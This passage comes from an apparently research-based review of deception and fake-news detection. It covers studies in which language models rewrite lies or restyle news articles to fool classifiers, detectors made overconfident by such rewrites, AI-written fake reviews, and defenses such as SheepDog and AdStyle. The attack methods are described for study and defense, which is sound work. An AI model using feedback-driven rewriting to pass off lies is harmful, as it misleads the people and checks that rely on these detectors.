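That robustness disappeared in a second experiment, in which the newer GPT-4o tailored its rewrites to a specific judge. One set targeted people who rate detail. The other targeted the word-counting classifier, and the attacker had access to the words that classifier relied on and its score for each story. The row for the original lies comes from the first experiment.

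| Target of the rewriting | People rating detail (AUC) | Word-counting classifier (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original lies) | 0.58 | 64% |
| People | 0.50 | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.61 | 51% |

Each attack reduced its target's accuracy to chance and left the other judge's about the same, so people and the classifier evidently relied on different cues. The classifier's most useful words included "ago", "year" and "recent", which a rewrite can add or remove without making a story any richer. There may be no style that makes a lie seem truthful to every judge, so a liar would have to write for a particular one.

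The rewrites also preserved the story. Kleinberg and colleagues asked 244 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each version followed from the original summary. The unmodified lies averaged 3.89, and the two kinds of rewrite averaged 3.83 and 3.85.

This might help a defender when the liar doesn't know who will judge the story, because the liar can't tailor the rewrite to that judge. But the experiment didn't test a rewrite aimed at both judges at once, which a careful liar would want. People also had little accuracy to lose, since they were only slightly better than chance on the original stories (AUC 0.58).

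### People and a model attack the same classifier

The attacker in that second experiment had inside information. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave their attackers only feedback and compared a model with people.

The target classifier was ModernBERT, a transformer model fine-tuned on Hippocorpus stories cut to roughly 500 characters. It correctly classified 78% of stories it hadn't seen in training, with an AUC of 0.86. Each attacker received one story and tried to reverse its classification by making a lie look truthful or a truth look deceptive. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, the attacker saw the new classification and the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker stopped when the classification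 flipped or after ten attempts.

Pfründer and colleagues collected 330 sequences from people and 330 from Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model. They dropped 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 model sequences whose rewrites were too short. Independent raters then judged how well the rewrites matched a summary of the original story. The model's rewrites matched it as well as the original stories did. The human rewrites matched it less well, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human sequences, nearly a quarter of those remaining. This left 501 sequences, 223 from people and 278 from the model.

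| Attacker | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

When rewriting lies, the model also needed fewer attempts than people to reach its largest effect, an average of 2.4 compared with 4.2. Feedback helped but wasn't essential. On the first attempt, given only the original story's score, the model flipped the classification of 53.8% of the lies. People needed up to ten attempts to do about as well.

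To find the reason, Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of the wording before and after rewriting, most of them taken from the theories of deception covered earlier. People changed several of these features in opposite directions depending on the goal. To make a truth look deceptive, they added words about thinking and lowered the score for reality monitoring, which mainly adds up words for perception, place, time and emotion. They did the reverse to make a lie look truthful. The model raised that score and cut words about thinking in both cases, and it made the text harder to read by seven to nine school grades on the Flesch–Kincaid scale.

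The model rewrites in one style, and this classifier happens to label that style truthful. One invented story described a breakfast with a niece in plain, slightly clumsy sentences, and the classifier labeled it deceptive with 84% confidence. The model's first version described the pair as "savoring the treat" and creating "lasting memories", and the classifier's confidence that the story was deceptive fell to 50%.

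A control experiment supports this reading. When Llama 3.3 paraphrased the stories with no mention of lies or classifiers, 35.4% of the lies passed as truths, while less than 1% of the truths passed as lies. Trying to deceive the classifier raised the share of lies that passed to 53.8% on the first try, so much of the effect comes from rewording alone. A liar who wants only better grammar, a translation or a summary may therefore get past such a classifier by accident.

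Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't make a truth look like a lie because it lacks a representation of how deceptive people write. They argue that training for helpful and honest answers treats dishonesty as getting facts wrong, which teaches a model little about the wording of a sincere-sounding lie. They also draw on truth-default theory to argue that a lie only needs to lose its suspicious features to pass, whereas an attacker has to add such features to make a truth look false, and sweeping rewrites are good at removing features.

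The human results count against this second explanation. If the classifier were easier to fool in one direction, people should have succeeded more often in that direction, but they succeeded about equally often in both. The explanation about training is plausible but untested. The model received only one kind of instruction and no examples of deceptive writing, and a few examples might have changed the result.

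### How a classifier can miss 91% of lies and still rank them

After the model's attacks, the classifier's recall on lies was 0.09, though its AUC was 0.77. The two figures are compatible because recall, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off for classifying a text as a lie.

A classifier that is correct and 90% confident about both a lie and a truth gives the lie a truthfulness score of 10% and the truth a score of 90%. On average, the language model's best rewrite lowered the classifier's confidence in its original verdict by 59 points for lies and 9 points for truths. In this example, changes of that size would raise the lie's score to 69% and lower the truth's to 81%. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier would call both truthful. The truth still scores higher, so a cut-off of 75% would classify both correctly.

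How much could a better cut-off recover? If the scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off gives

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2)

when lies and truths are equally common. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, the bell-curve function from the previous section. For the unattacked classifier, with an AUC of 0.86, the formula gives 78%, which matches its measured accuracy.

| Texts | AUC | Accuracy at the usual cut-off | Estimated accuracy at the best cut-off |
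|---|---|---|---|
| Test stories before any attack | 0.86 | 78% | 78% |
| After the model's attacks | 0.77 | 46% | 70% |
| After people's attacks | 0.59 | 48% | 56% |

By this estimate, moving the cut-off would undo most of the damage from the model but little from people. I would not rely on that in practice.

In this experiment, the attacker stopped as soon as the verdict flipped at the 50% cut-off. If the operator raises the cut-off to 75%, an attacker with feedback can keep trying, because the model typically used only two or three of its ten attempts. A stricter cut-off also falsely accuses more honest people. At the usual setting, the classifier already labels 27% of the true stories in an ordinary test set deceptive.

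Unless the cut-off is changed, a "truthful" verdict becomes almost worthless. In the earlier example of 10,000 statements, of which 5% were lies, 1.8% of the statements the program cleared were lies. At the rates in this experiment, the program would clear 453 of the 500 lies and 9,101 of the 9,500 true statements. Lies would then make up 4.7% of the cleared statements, barely below the 5% in the full set.

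These results have limited generality because Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. Before the attacks, it ranked every lie in this set below every truth, so the fall in AUC for these texts should be measured from 1.0 to 0.77, not from 0.86. The selection may also exaggerate the attacks' effect. Texts picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely after any change, which could have helped some lies pass as truths. This can't fully explain the result, because the researchers picked the truths in the same way and plain paraphrasing moved them by only about one point.

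The comparison also involves only one attacking model, Llama 3.3, which the researchers chose because it was the most effective of three. It lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 60 points on lies and 10 on truths. The gap was smaller for Gemma 4 (46 and 10) and Qwen 3 (35 and 17). None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026.

The classifier still performed above chance after both kinds of attack, although Pfründer and colleagues had predicted, before collecting the data, that it would perform at chance after either. The 95% interval for its AUC was 0.71 to 0.83 after the model's attacks and 0.51 to 0.66 after people's.

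The attack was also tested on only one classifier, which did poorly on other kinds of lies. Without any attack, it scored 57% on hotel reviews, 51% on opinions, 56% on stated intentions and 59% on court testimony. It had mostly learned to recognize invented Hippocorpus stories. Evading it is therefore weaker evidence about deception cues in general than a reader might infer from the 90.6%, though a deployed detector could easily have the same weakness.

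Rewriting does leave its own traces. Programs trained on the 30 features distinguished original stories from rewritten ones with about 80% accuracy. But the rewritten stories included both truths and lies, so detecting a rewrite didn't show whether the story was true.

### Reviews of stays that never happened

Online reviews raise the same confusion between who wrote a text and whether it is true, on a larger scale. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* points out that a computer-generated review is deceptive about identity, because a machine's text is passed off as a person's. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, go further and treat a chatbot's hotel review as inherently deceptive, since a chatbot can't stay at a hotel. They found that ChatGPT's reviews were more emotional, more analytic and harder to read than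 human ones.

Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, then built a classifier on this idea. They estimated 13 traits of the apparent writer from each review's wording, including age, gender, empathy and personality. Using those traits alone, the classifier separated ChatGPT's reviews from truthful human ones with an AUC of 0.966. It's tempting to read that as excellent lie detection. The other comparisons suggest otherwise:

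| Reviews compared | Do both describe invented stays? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and truthful people | No | 0.966 |
| ChatGPT and lying people | Yes | 0.925 |
| Truthful people and lying people | No | 0.678 |

The classifier did nearly as well when both sets of reviews were fake, so most of its success came from recognising ChatGPT. It did much worse when people wrote both sets and only honesty differed. ChatGPT's reviews were recognisable partly because their apparent personality varied less from review to review than that of human writers. GPT-4's reviews were closer to human ones on many of the personality traits.

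What the design lacks is a set of honest reviews in a machine's words.

| | Real stay | Invented stay |
|---|---|---|
| A person words the review | 400 reviews | 400 reviews |
| ChatGPT words the review | None | 400 reviews |

A guest who stayed at the hotel and asked ChatGPT to turn some notes into a review would belong in the empty cell. A classifier trained on the other three cells would probably label that review deceptive. *MAiDE-up* (2024) is much larger, with 10,000 real reviews and 10,000 GPT-written fakes across ten languages, but has the same gap. Researchers can use such collections to train a detector of machine text, but not to test whether a style cue separates honest from dishonest users of the same model.

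Even telling whether a machine wrote a text becomes hard when someone makes it imitate human writing. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model imitate their length, tone and typing errors. They mixed 25 of these fakes with 25 real reviews and showed them to 288 people in the UK, who were right 50.8% of the time. People recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes. Kovács found much the same with GPT-4 restaurant reviews, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). His participants spotted about a third of them, and felt more confident when they mistook one for human writing.

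Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, and none exceeded 50% accuracy. The models labelled nearly every review real and caught only 9% of the fakes on average. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, recognised almost none of them.

People distrusted glowing reviews, so they did well on enthusiastic fakes and badly on enthusiastic real ones. Most of the models tended to classify long reviews as real, which helped with long real reviews and hurt with long fakes. In both cases the gains and losses cancelled out, as happens when a cue is about equally common in real and fake reviews (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

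The test used only fifty reviews, and the seven models worked without labelled examples. A trained classifier might do better. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36. Meng and colleagues couldn't confirm that difference statistically with 25 of each, but a classifier trained on thousands of examples might be able to use it. These results don't conflict with Giorgi and colleagues' high scores, which came from a trained classifier and from reviews that weren't written to copy the roughness of real ones.

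Meng and colleagues recommend that review sites verify purchases instead of relying on anyone's judgement of the text. A purchase record doesn't prove that a review is honest, but it gives a real customer who used ChatGPT the same standing as one who didn't.

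## Can style separate reliable from unreliable news, and does that survive restyling?

Unlike an alibi or a hotel review, a news story usually isn't a first-hand account, so its wording can't reflect the writer's memory of the event, and whoever writes a false story may well believe it. The argument for judging news by its style rests instead on editorial habits. A newspaper with editors tends to name its sources, give figures and keep its tone flat, while a site that earns its money from outrage has less reason to. On that argument, style indicates what kind of outlet published a story, but not necessarily whether the story is false. Early research often failed to separate the two.

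### How unreliable outlets write

*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared about 14,000 articles from established news organisations with about 60,000 from seven sites that publish satire, hoaxes or propaganda. For each kind of word, the table shows its average use in the unreliable articles divided by its average use in the trusted ones.

| Kind of word | Unreliable ÷ trusted |
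|---|---|
| Swear words | 7.00 |
| "You" and related words | 6.73 |
| "I" and related words | 2.06 |
| Strongly subjective words, such as "brilliant" | 1.51 |
| Hedges, such as "claims" | 1.19 |
| Superlatives | 1.17 |
| Words about money | 0.57 |
| Words about hearing, which often introduce a source | 0.50 |
| Numbers | 0.43 |

The pronoun results conflict with Newman and colleagues' finding that liars use "I" less. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that editors at trusted outlets remove personal-sounding language, which would explain the results without any link to lying. The ratios close to 1 are less trustworthy than the others because the paper describes its figures as average counts per article, and the unreliable articles were about a third longer. If the counts weren't adjusted for length, that difference alone could produce the results for hedges and superlatives.

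*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared real, fake and satirical stories, mostly about US politics. The fake stories were shorter and more repetitive, with less punctuation. Their headlines were longer, contained more proper nouns, and often stated the article's main claim. Horne and Adalı conclude that fake news targets people who won't read past the headline, and that it is more like satire than like real news.

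The two papers disagree about length because unreliable sites can run either shorter or longer articles than established news. In Rashkin and colleagues' collection, articles averaged 204 words on the hoax site American News, 541 in established news, and 1,169 on the propaganda site Activist Report. Length therefore helps to identify a site, but it would be a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar site was reliable.

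### What a classifier learns from outlet labels

Checking thousands of articles takes a lot of work, so researchers often label them by publisher. For their own dataset, Horne and Adalı picked ten well-known news organisations and eight fake-news sites, then drew political stories from each at random. Every fake-news site had published at least one story that fact-checkers rated false. That doesn't make a random story from the same site false, and a classifier trained on such labels can do well just by learning the style of particular sites, such as Infowars.

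Rashkin and colleagues' own test shows the same problem. They trained a classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The training articles for each unreliable class came from a single site, which for satire was *The Onion*. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.91 on new articles from the same sites and 0.65 on articles from other sites, compared with 0.26 for guessing. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to other outlets, but the phrases it weighted most heavily for trusted news included "washington" and "on monday", which are conventions of news agencies.

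Potthast and colleagues designed their study to avoid both problems. Four BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked posts and linked articles from nine publishers over seven workdays before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left and three on the right. Potthast and colleagues recovered 1,627 of the articles and counted those rated "mostly false" or "a mixture of true and false" as fake news. They tested the classifier on publishers whose articles were not in its training data. They used a separate collection for satire.

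| Task | F1 of the style classifier | F1 if every article gets the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Find hyperpartisan articles | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Find satire among real news | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Find fake news among hyperpartisan articles | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The 0.46 comes from training separate classifiers for left-wing and right-wing articles. Of the articles these classifiers labeled fake, 43% were fake, compared with 39% of all the articles. A flagged article was therefore only slightly more likely to be fake than any other article in the set, although the same features identified hyperpartisan articles fairly well.

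The fact-checkers' counts also show how large an error outlet labels can cause. The six hyperpartisan publishers produced 749 of the 1,563 articles that made a factual claim, including 291 of the 299 fake ones. If articles were labelled by publisher, a perfect detector of hyperpartisan publishers would appear to be 100% accurate. It would catch 97% of the fake news, but 61% of the articles it flagged would be mostly true.

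Potthast and colleagues still propose such a detector as a first filter for human fact-checkers, who could then skip about half the articles and miss very little. It would apply to both political extremes because their styles were similar. A classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles labeled 74% of left-wing articles as right-wing.

Potthast and colleagues found that fake news was closer in style to real news than to satire, which contradicts Horne and Adalı. Both results could be true of the articles each study used. Horne and Adalı compared fake-news sites with outlets such as the BBC, which would exaggerate the difference between fake and real news. Potthast and colleagues took their fake and real articles from one collection and their satire from another, which would make fake and real news look more alike and satire more distinct.

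Style can also be tested on single statements, with no outlet involved. Rashkin and colleagues used quotations from public figures that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They kept each speaker's quotations in the same data split so that a classifier couldn't benefit from recognising the speaker. Their best models separated more truthful from less truthful quotations with a macro F1 of 0.56, compared with about 0.49 for a coin flip.

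### Swapping the styles

A classifier that relies on an outlet's style is vulnerable to restyling, which means rewriting a text in another tone or register while keeping its claims. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested this in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* by giving GPT-3.5 a one-line instruction to rewrite an article in the style of a named publisher. In the main test, GPT-3.5 rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

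They attacked thirteen detectors on three datasets. PolitiFact contains political stories, GossipCop contains celebrity stories, and LUN draws on Rashkin and colleagues' collection and labels articles by outlet. Ten of the detectors were trained on labelled articles, and the other three were language models simply asked whether an article was real or fake. The table gives macro F1 before and after the swap for three of the thirteen.

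| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled articles | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |

Later papers usually cite this work for a fall in F1 of "up to 38%". That figure comes from one model on one dataset, LLaMA2-13B on LUN, and it is a fall of 38 points, more than half of the original score. The ten trained detectors lost 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop and 13 to 32 on LUN. Their heaviest losses were on LUN, where an article's label comes from its outlet, as one would expect if the detectors had mostly learned house styles.

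Later papers tend to describe the attack as disguising fake news, but Wu and colleagues rewrote the real articles too. Someone spreading a false story controls only that story and can't rewrite Reuters articles in a tabloid style. The test is therefore a good way to find out whether a detector depends on style, but a poor estimate of how many disguised fake stories would evade detection in practice.

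The other test sets suggest that the rewritten real articles caused much of the drop in score. Rewriting the fake articles in the style of the *New York Times* instead of CNN changed RoBERTa's score on LUN by only about 0.01. Rewriting the real articles in the style of the British tabloid *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer* raised it from 0.52 to 0.68.

The labels of the rewritten articles are also somewhat doubtful. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether an article's central claims survived a change of tone, and report that they generally did. But a tabloid version could keep the central claim and still add insinuation or exaggeration, which would make "fake" a more reasonable answer than the scoring implies.

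### Wrong without becoming less sure

A wrong answer does less harm if the detector reports low confidence, because a person can then check the article. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested whether detectors do this. They gave Wu and colleagues' articles to three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asked each whether an article was real or fake, and recorded the probability it assigned to its answer. The table shows accuracy on the original articles and on the most damaging of the four restyled test sets.

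| Model | PolitiFact | LUN | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74% → 33% | 87% → 37% | 60% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% → 32% | 89% → 41% | 62% → 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% → 37% | 77% → 40% | 59% → 36% |

All nine results under attack are below the 50% expected from guessing, by more than chance would explain. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so its figures are rough. The models were already weak on GossipCop before the attack.

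Singh and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

LLaMA-3-8B's calibration error, which would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, was 0.016 on the original LUN articles and averaged about 0.34 over the four restyled sets. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, but the error figures imply that its average confidence was still as high as 82%, compared with roughly 87% before. An operator who sent only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed most of the failures.

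The paper also traces where in the network this happens. It uses the logit lens, a technique that converts the model's state after each of the network's layers into a provisional answer. On original articles, the models became overconfident when an answer first formed, then lowered their confidence in the last few layers. On restyled articles, this late correction largely failed.

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote articles of both kinds in one of four tones. Objective and neutral versions changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10. Sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to 58–83% of its original level.

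Singh and colleagues don't report results separately for real and fake articles, so their experiment can't show whether a liar gains much by writing soberly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of real and fake articles, and a model labels 80% of each correctly. If sober wording makes the model more likely to answer "real", it might then label 95% of the real articles and 65% of the fakes correctly. Accuracy would still be 80%, but the share of fakes that pass as real would have risen from 20% to 35%.

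The attack results allow a partial estimate of how the errors divide between real and fake articles. LLaMA-3-8B classified about 37% of the LUN articles correctly when the real ones were in the style of the *National Enquirer*, and about 59% when they were in the style of *The Sun*. If the CNN versions of the fakes were the same in both sets, the whole difference comes from the real articles, which are half of each set. The model's recall on real articles was therefore about 44 points lower for the *National Enquirer* versions, so it failed to recognise at least 44% of those as real. The share of fakes that passed as real could be anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths.

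This agrees with the pattern in Wu and colleagues' test sets. Much of the collapse comes from models rejecting true stories that sound like tabloid stories. How well soberly written false stories pass as true is less certain than the usual summary suggests.

Two other explanations are possible. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, and its sensational versions may be unusually alike. The models might also do worse at any task on such odd text, not just at judging truth. As a control, Singh and colleagues suggest asking the models to name each article's topic, which they call the most important experiment still to do.

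### True stories that sound wrong

Some honest journalism is emotional and personal even when no attacker has restyled it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) compared 1,421 celebrity stories with 379 public-affairs stories, all real articles from GossipCop. Four much larger models judged each article from its text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the celebrity stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the public-affairs stories. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the two kinds of story.

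A low false alarm rate isn't enough to show good judgement, since a model that called every story real would raise no false alarms. For DeepSeek, we also know that it caught 51% of fake celebrity stories. Given its false alarm rate of 17.5%, a flag from DeepSeek has a likelihood ratio of about 0.51/0.175, or 2.9. If one celebrity story in ten were fake, only about a quarter of the stories it flagged would be fake.

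Lai tested whether tone caused the false alarms by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true celebrity stories in the style of hard news. If gossipy wording was the cause, the models should have raised fewer false alarms on the rewritten stories.

| Model | Called fake before | Called fake after | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 2 | 7 |

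They didn't drop. GPT-5.2 called more stories fake after the rewriting, but it made seven new errors and corrected two, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the changes in DeepSeek's answers may not be due to the rewriting. When Lai later repeated the original question on the 249 true celebrity stories that DeepSeek had called fake, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 without any rewriting.

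The reasons the models gave suggest that the subject matter led to the false alarms. Lai coded 85 false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In about a third, the stated reason was that claims about private life are impossible to verify, and in a quarter it was that entertainment reporting is unreliable as a genre. A few gave both reasons, and another third gave neither. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but a bias against celebrity news would explain why a sober rewrite made no difference, since a rewritten story about a celebrity's divorce is still celebrity news.

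When told to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news, DeepSeek corrected half of the false alarms that had persisted on the second run, with no detectable drop in the number of fake stories it caught. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

Lai, like Singh and colleagues, found that a sober rewrite changes little overall. Lai didn't test sensational rewrites, where the small models failed, so it's unclear whether larger and newer models still have that weakness. Older evidence suggests they might. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, found that GPT-4's AUC on PolitiFact stories fell from 0.78 to 0.60 when the articles were in the style of the *National Enquirer*.

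Detectors can also flag honest writers who use a language model. Lai reports that Su and colleagues found in 2023 that fake-news detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than fake news written by people, and also misclassified true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. As with the hotel-review collections, the cause may be too few honest texts worded by a language model. These false alarms do more harm as more reporters use models to edit or translate their work.

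### Rating the source instead of the story

A related practice is to ask a language model how reliable a news source is. The model's rating can depend on both the wording of the articles and what its training data contained about the outlet, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a high rating for the BBC may be based on the prose or only on the name.

Lai cites work by Loru and colleagues (2025) suggesting that models judging credibility may rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about the context, and may mistake a text's form for its reliability. Lai also reports that Germani and Spitale (2025) found that models' judgements shifted systematically when the researchers changed the source named for a text. Agreement between a model's ratings and expert ratings of famous outlets is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can read style.

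A fair test would vary outlet name and wording separately, giving a model the same articles under different outlet names and different wordings under the same name. New sites are the most important case in practice. The model has no information about their reputation, so its judgement has to depend mostly on the wording, which a site's owner can have another model write.

Models may do better when asked to identify signs of credibility than when asked for a verdict. Lai reports that Leite and colleagues had models extract separate credibility signals from articles and fed them to a classifier, which improved its judgements, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of news. The classifier still learns how to weigh those signals from labelled examples, so the question of where the labels came from returns.

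### Training a detector to ignore tone

If a detector changes its answer when only the tone changes, one remedy is to penalise it for that during training. Wu and colleagues did this with a system called SheepDog. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional one. The detector, a RoBERTa model, then learns by reducing the sum of three penalties:

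total = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer on the original article. L_style grows as the predictions for the two rewrites move away from the prediction for the original, and is zero when all three match. L_attr penalizes the detector for wrongly predicting which of four faults an article has, such as a lack of credible sources. GPT-3.5 labels the faults in the fake articles, and every real article is automatically labeled as having none.

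The next table gives macro F1 when fake articles are in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SheepDog without the list of faults | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Full SheepDog | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the rewrites. The gain is large on LUN and modest on the other datasets, because the plain detector had lost less on those. SheepDog also did better on LUN with no attack, at 0.93 against 0.82. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LUN's test articles coming from outlets missing from its training articles, so that a detector tied to house styles fails on them. That explanation is doubtful, because they also describe a random split, which would normally put the same outlets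 in both sets.

SheepDog's protection depends on the tones of the rewrites it was trained on, and attackers won't limit themselves to those tones. When training included "emotionally triggering" rewrites but no "sensational" ones, its score on LUN under attack dropped from 0.86 to about 0.77.

Park and colleagues address this with AdStyle, which searches for the tones that most impair the detector. In each of ten rounds, a language model receives earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and generates 30 new ones. The score is |0.5 − AUC|, so the lowest-scoring instructions bring the detector closest to chance. AdStyle selects three that impair the detector, preserve the articles' meaning and differ from one another, then trains the detector on articles rewritten with them. Some of the instructions are strange, such as a request for a "haunting and macabre tone".

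In each test, the articles were rewritten in the style of one of four publishers, and the scores were averaged across the four. On PolitiFact, a plain detector's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 when the articles were rewritten, while SheepDog scored 0.90 and AdStyle 0.94 on the rewritten articles. AdStyle's lead over SheepDog was larger with a tenth of the training data (0.78 against 0.65), but very small on GossipCop with the full training data (0.872 against 0.867). AdStyle also kept its lead when a different model, Gemini-Pro, rewrote the articles.

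The plain detector still scored an AUC of 0.85 when the attacks put the whole test set in one style. This removes the stylistic difference between real and fake articles without reversing it, so the detector must have used something besides tone to rank them fairly well. That could be evidence of falsehood, or it could be that certain people and topics appear mostly in fake stories. AUC would not reflect a shift in scores that pushed articles across a fixed cut-off, as happened with the rewritten lies in the previous section. Those rewrites were so effective because the attacker revised them repeatedly while watching the detector's verdict, which none of the attacks here did.

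A third approach tries to remove the style before the detector decides. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract an article's topic and main events and to comment on whether the story conflicts with common sense. A smaller model then combines both with the original article. FactGuard reached a macro F1 of 0.805 on GossipCop and 0.801 on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, compared with about 0.77 and 0.75 for a plain language-model classifier.

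FactGuard still takes the original article, style included, as an input, and without it the score on Weibo21 fell to 0.72. On the same dataset, a classifier given only the extracted content scored 0.69, against 0.77 for one given only the original post. The extraction also leaves some style in. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the supposedly neutral summary of a post about a doctor keeps the line "He is the brightest star—salute to him!" More importantly, the paper reports no test on restyled articles, and better scores on ordinary articles don't show that a detector would withstand a change of style.

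All three systems also depend on their training labels. A detector that ignored tone completely could still learn which subjects unreliable sites like to cover. The terms that Rashkin and colleagues' classifier weighted heavily for propaganda included "vaccines" and "syria", and rewriting an article in a neutral tone leaves those words in place. Such a detector might flag a careful report about vaccines and pass a false one about a road closure. It would also have little basis for choosing between two equally sober articles that differed only in whether a parliament had passed or rejected a bill, since that would require looking up the vote.

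## Does polished writing still show competence and effort?

Employers, editors and admissions officers also judge people by their prose, usually to learn about the writer. A recruiter reads a cover letter to find out whether the applicant can do the job and wants it. Even a letter with forgettable content can help with that, because writing a good one takes time and some skill. A good letter is informative because it is hard to fake. Economists have a precise account of when such cues work and when they stop working.

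### Why a letter can be informative

In economics, a costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack that quality find the act harder or more expensive. Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Most later work applied it to education, but it fits cover letters just as well.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 40 of them able and 60 less able, and the employer can't tell them apart. Any applicant would put in up to 4 units of time and effort to be taken for able. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant 2 units. It takes a less able one 6, because someone who barely understands the job has to work harder to write sensibly about it.

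| | Able | Less able |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being taken for able | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of a tailored letter | 2 | 6 |
| Net gain from writing it | +2 | −2 |
| Cost with a writing tool | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Net gain if employers still trust letters | +3.9 | +3.9 |

Without the tool, only the able applicants write tailored letters. The less able could write one too, but for them it isn't worth the trouble. The employer is therefore right to trust the 40 tailored letters it receives.

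With the tool, all 100 applicants write letters. Only 40% of the letters now come from able people, the same share as among the applicants, so a letter has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of ability. An employer who notices this stops rewarding letters, including those that able people wrote without the tool.

The letter is informative only while being taken for able is worth more than the effort the letter takes an able applicant, but less than the effort it takes a less able one. A tool can therefore make the letter uninformative without eliminating the effort or making it equal for both groups. If a tool cut the effort to 1 for able applicants and 3.9 for the others, able applicants would still find the letter much easier to write, but everyone would send one because being taken for able would be worth more than either amount of effort.

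Real letters vary in quality, and employers see them alongside other information. So in practice the theory predicts that the link between good letters and hiring will weaken, but not necessarily disappear.

### Letters on Freelancer.com

Two groups of economists tested whether polished writing still shows competence and effort on Freelancer.com, a large website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short letter and a proposed price. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generates a letter from the job description. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

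*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored cover letters from 0 to 18 using nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about how well the letter was tailored to the job, such as whether the worker understood the task. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and a professional tone.

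Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their letters, but a letter's general quality made no detectable difference. That makes sense, because a worker can reuse one polished letter in many applications. Employers valued evidence of effort on the specific job, and a little effort was enough. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter.

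The table compares letters from before ChatGPT with letters sent after March 2024. Each dollar figure is how much a worker would have had to lower their bid to improve their chance of being hired as much as the better letter did.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of one extra point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
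| Rise in a hired worker's chance of a five-star finish, per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

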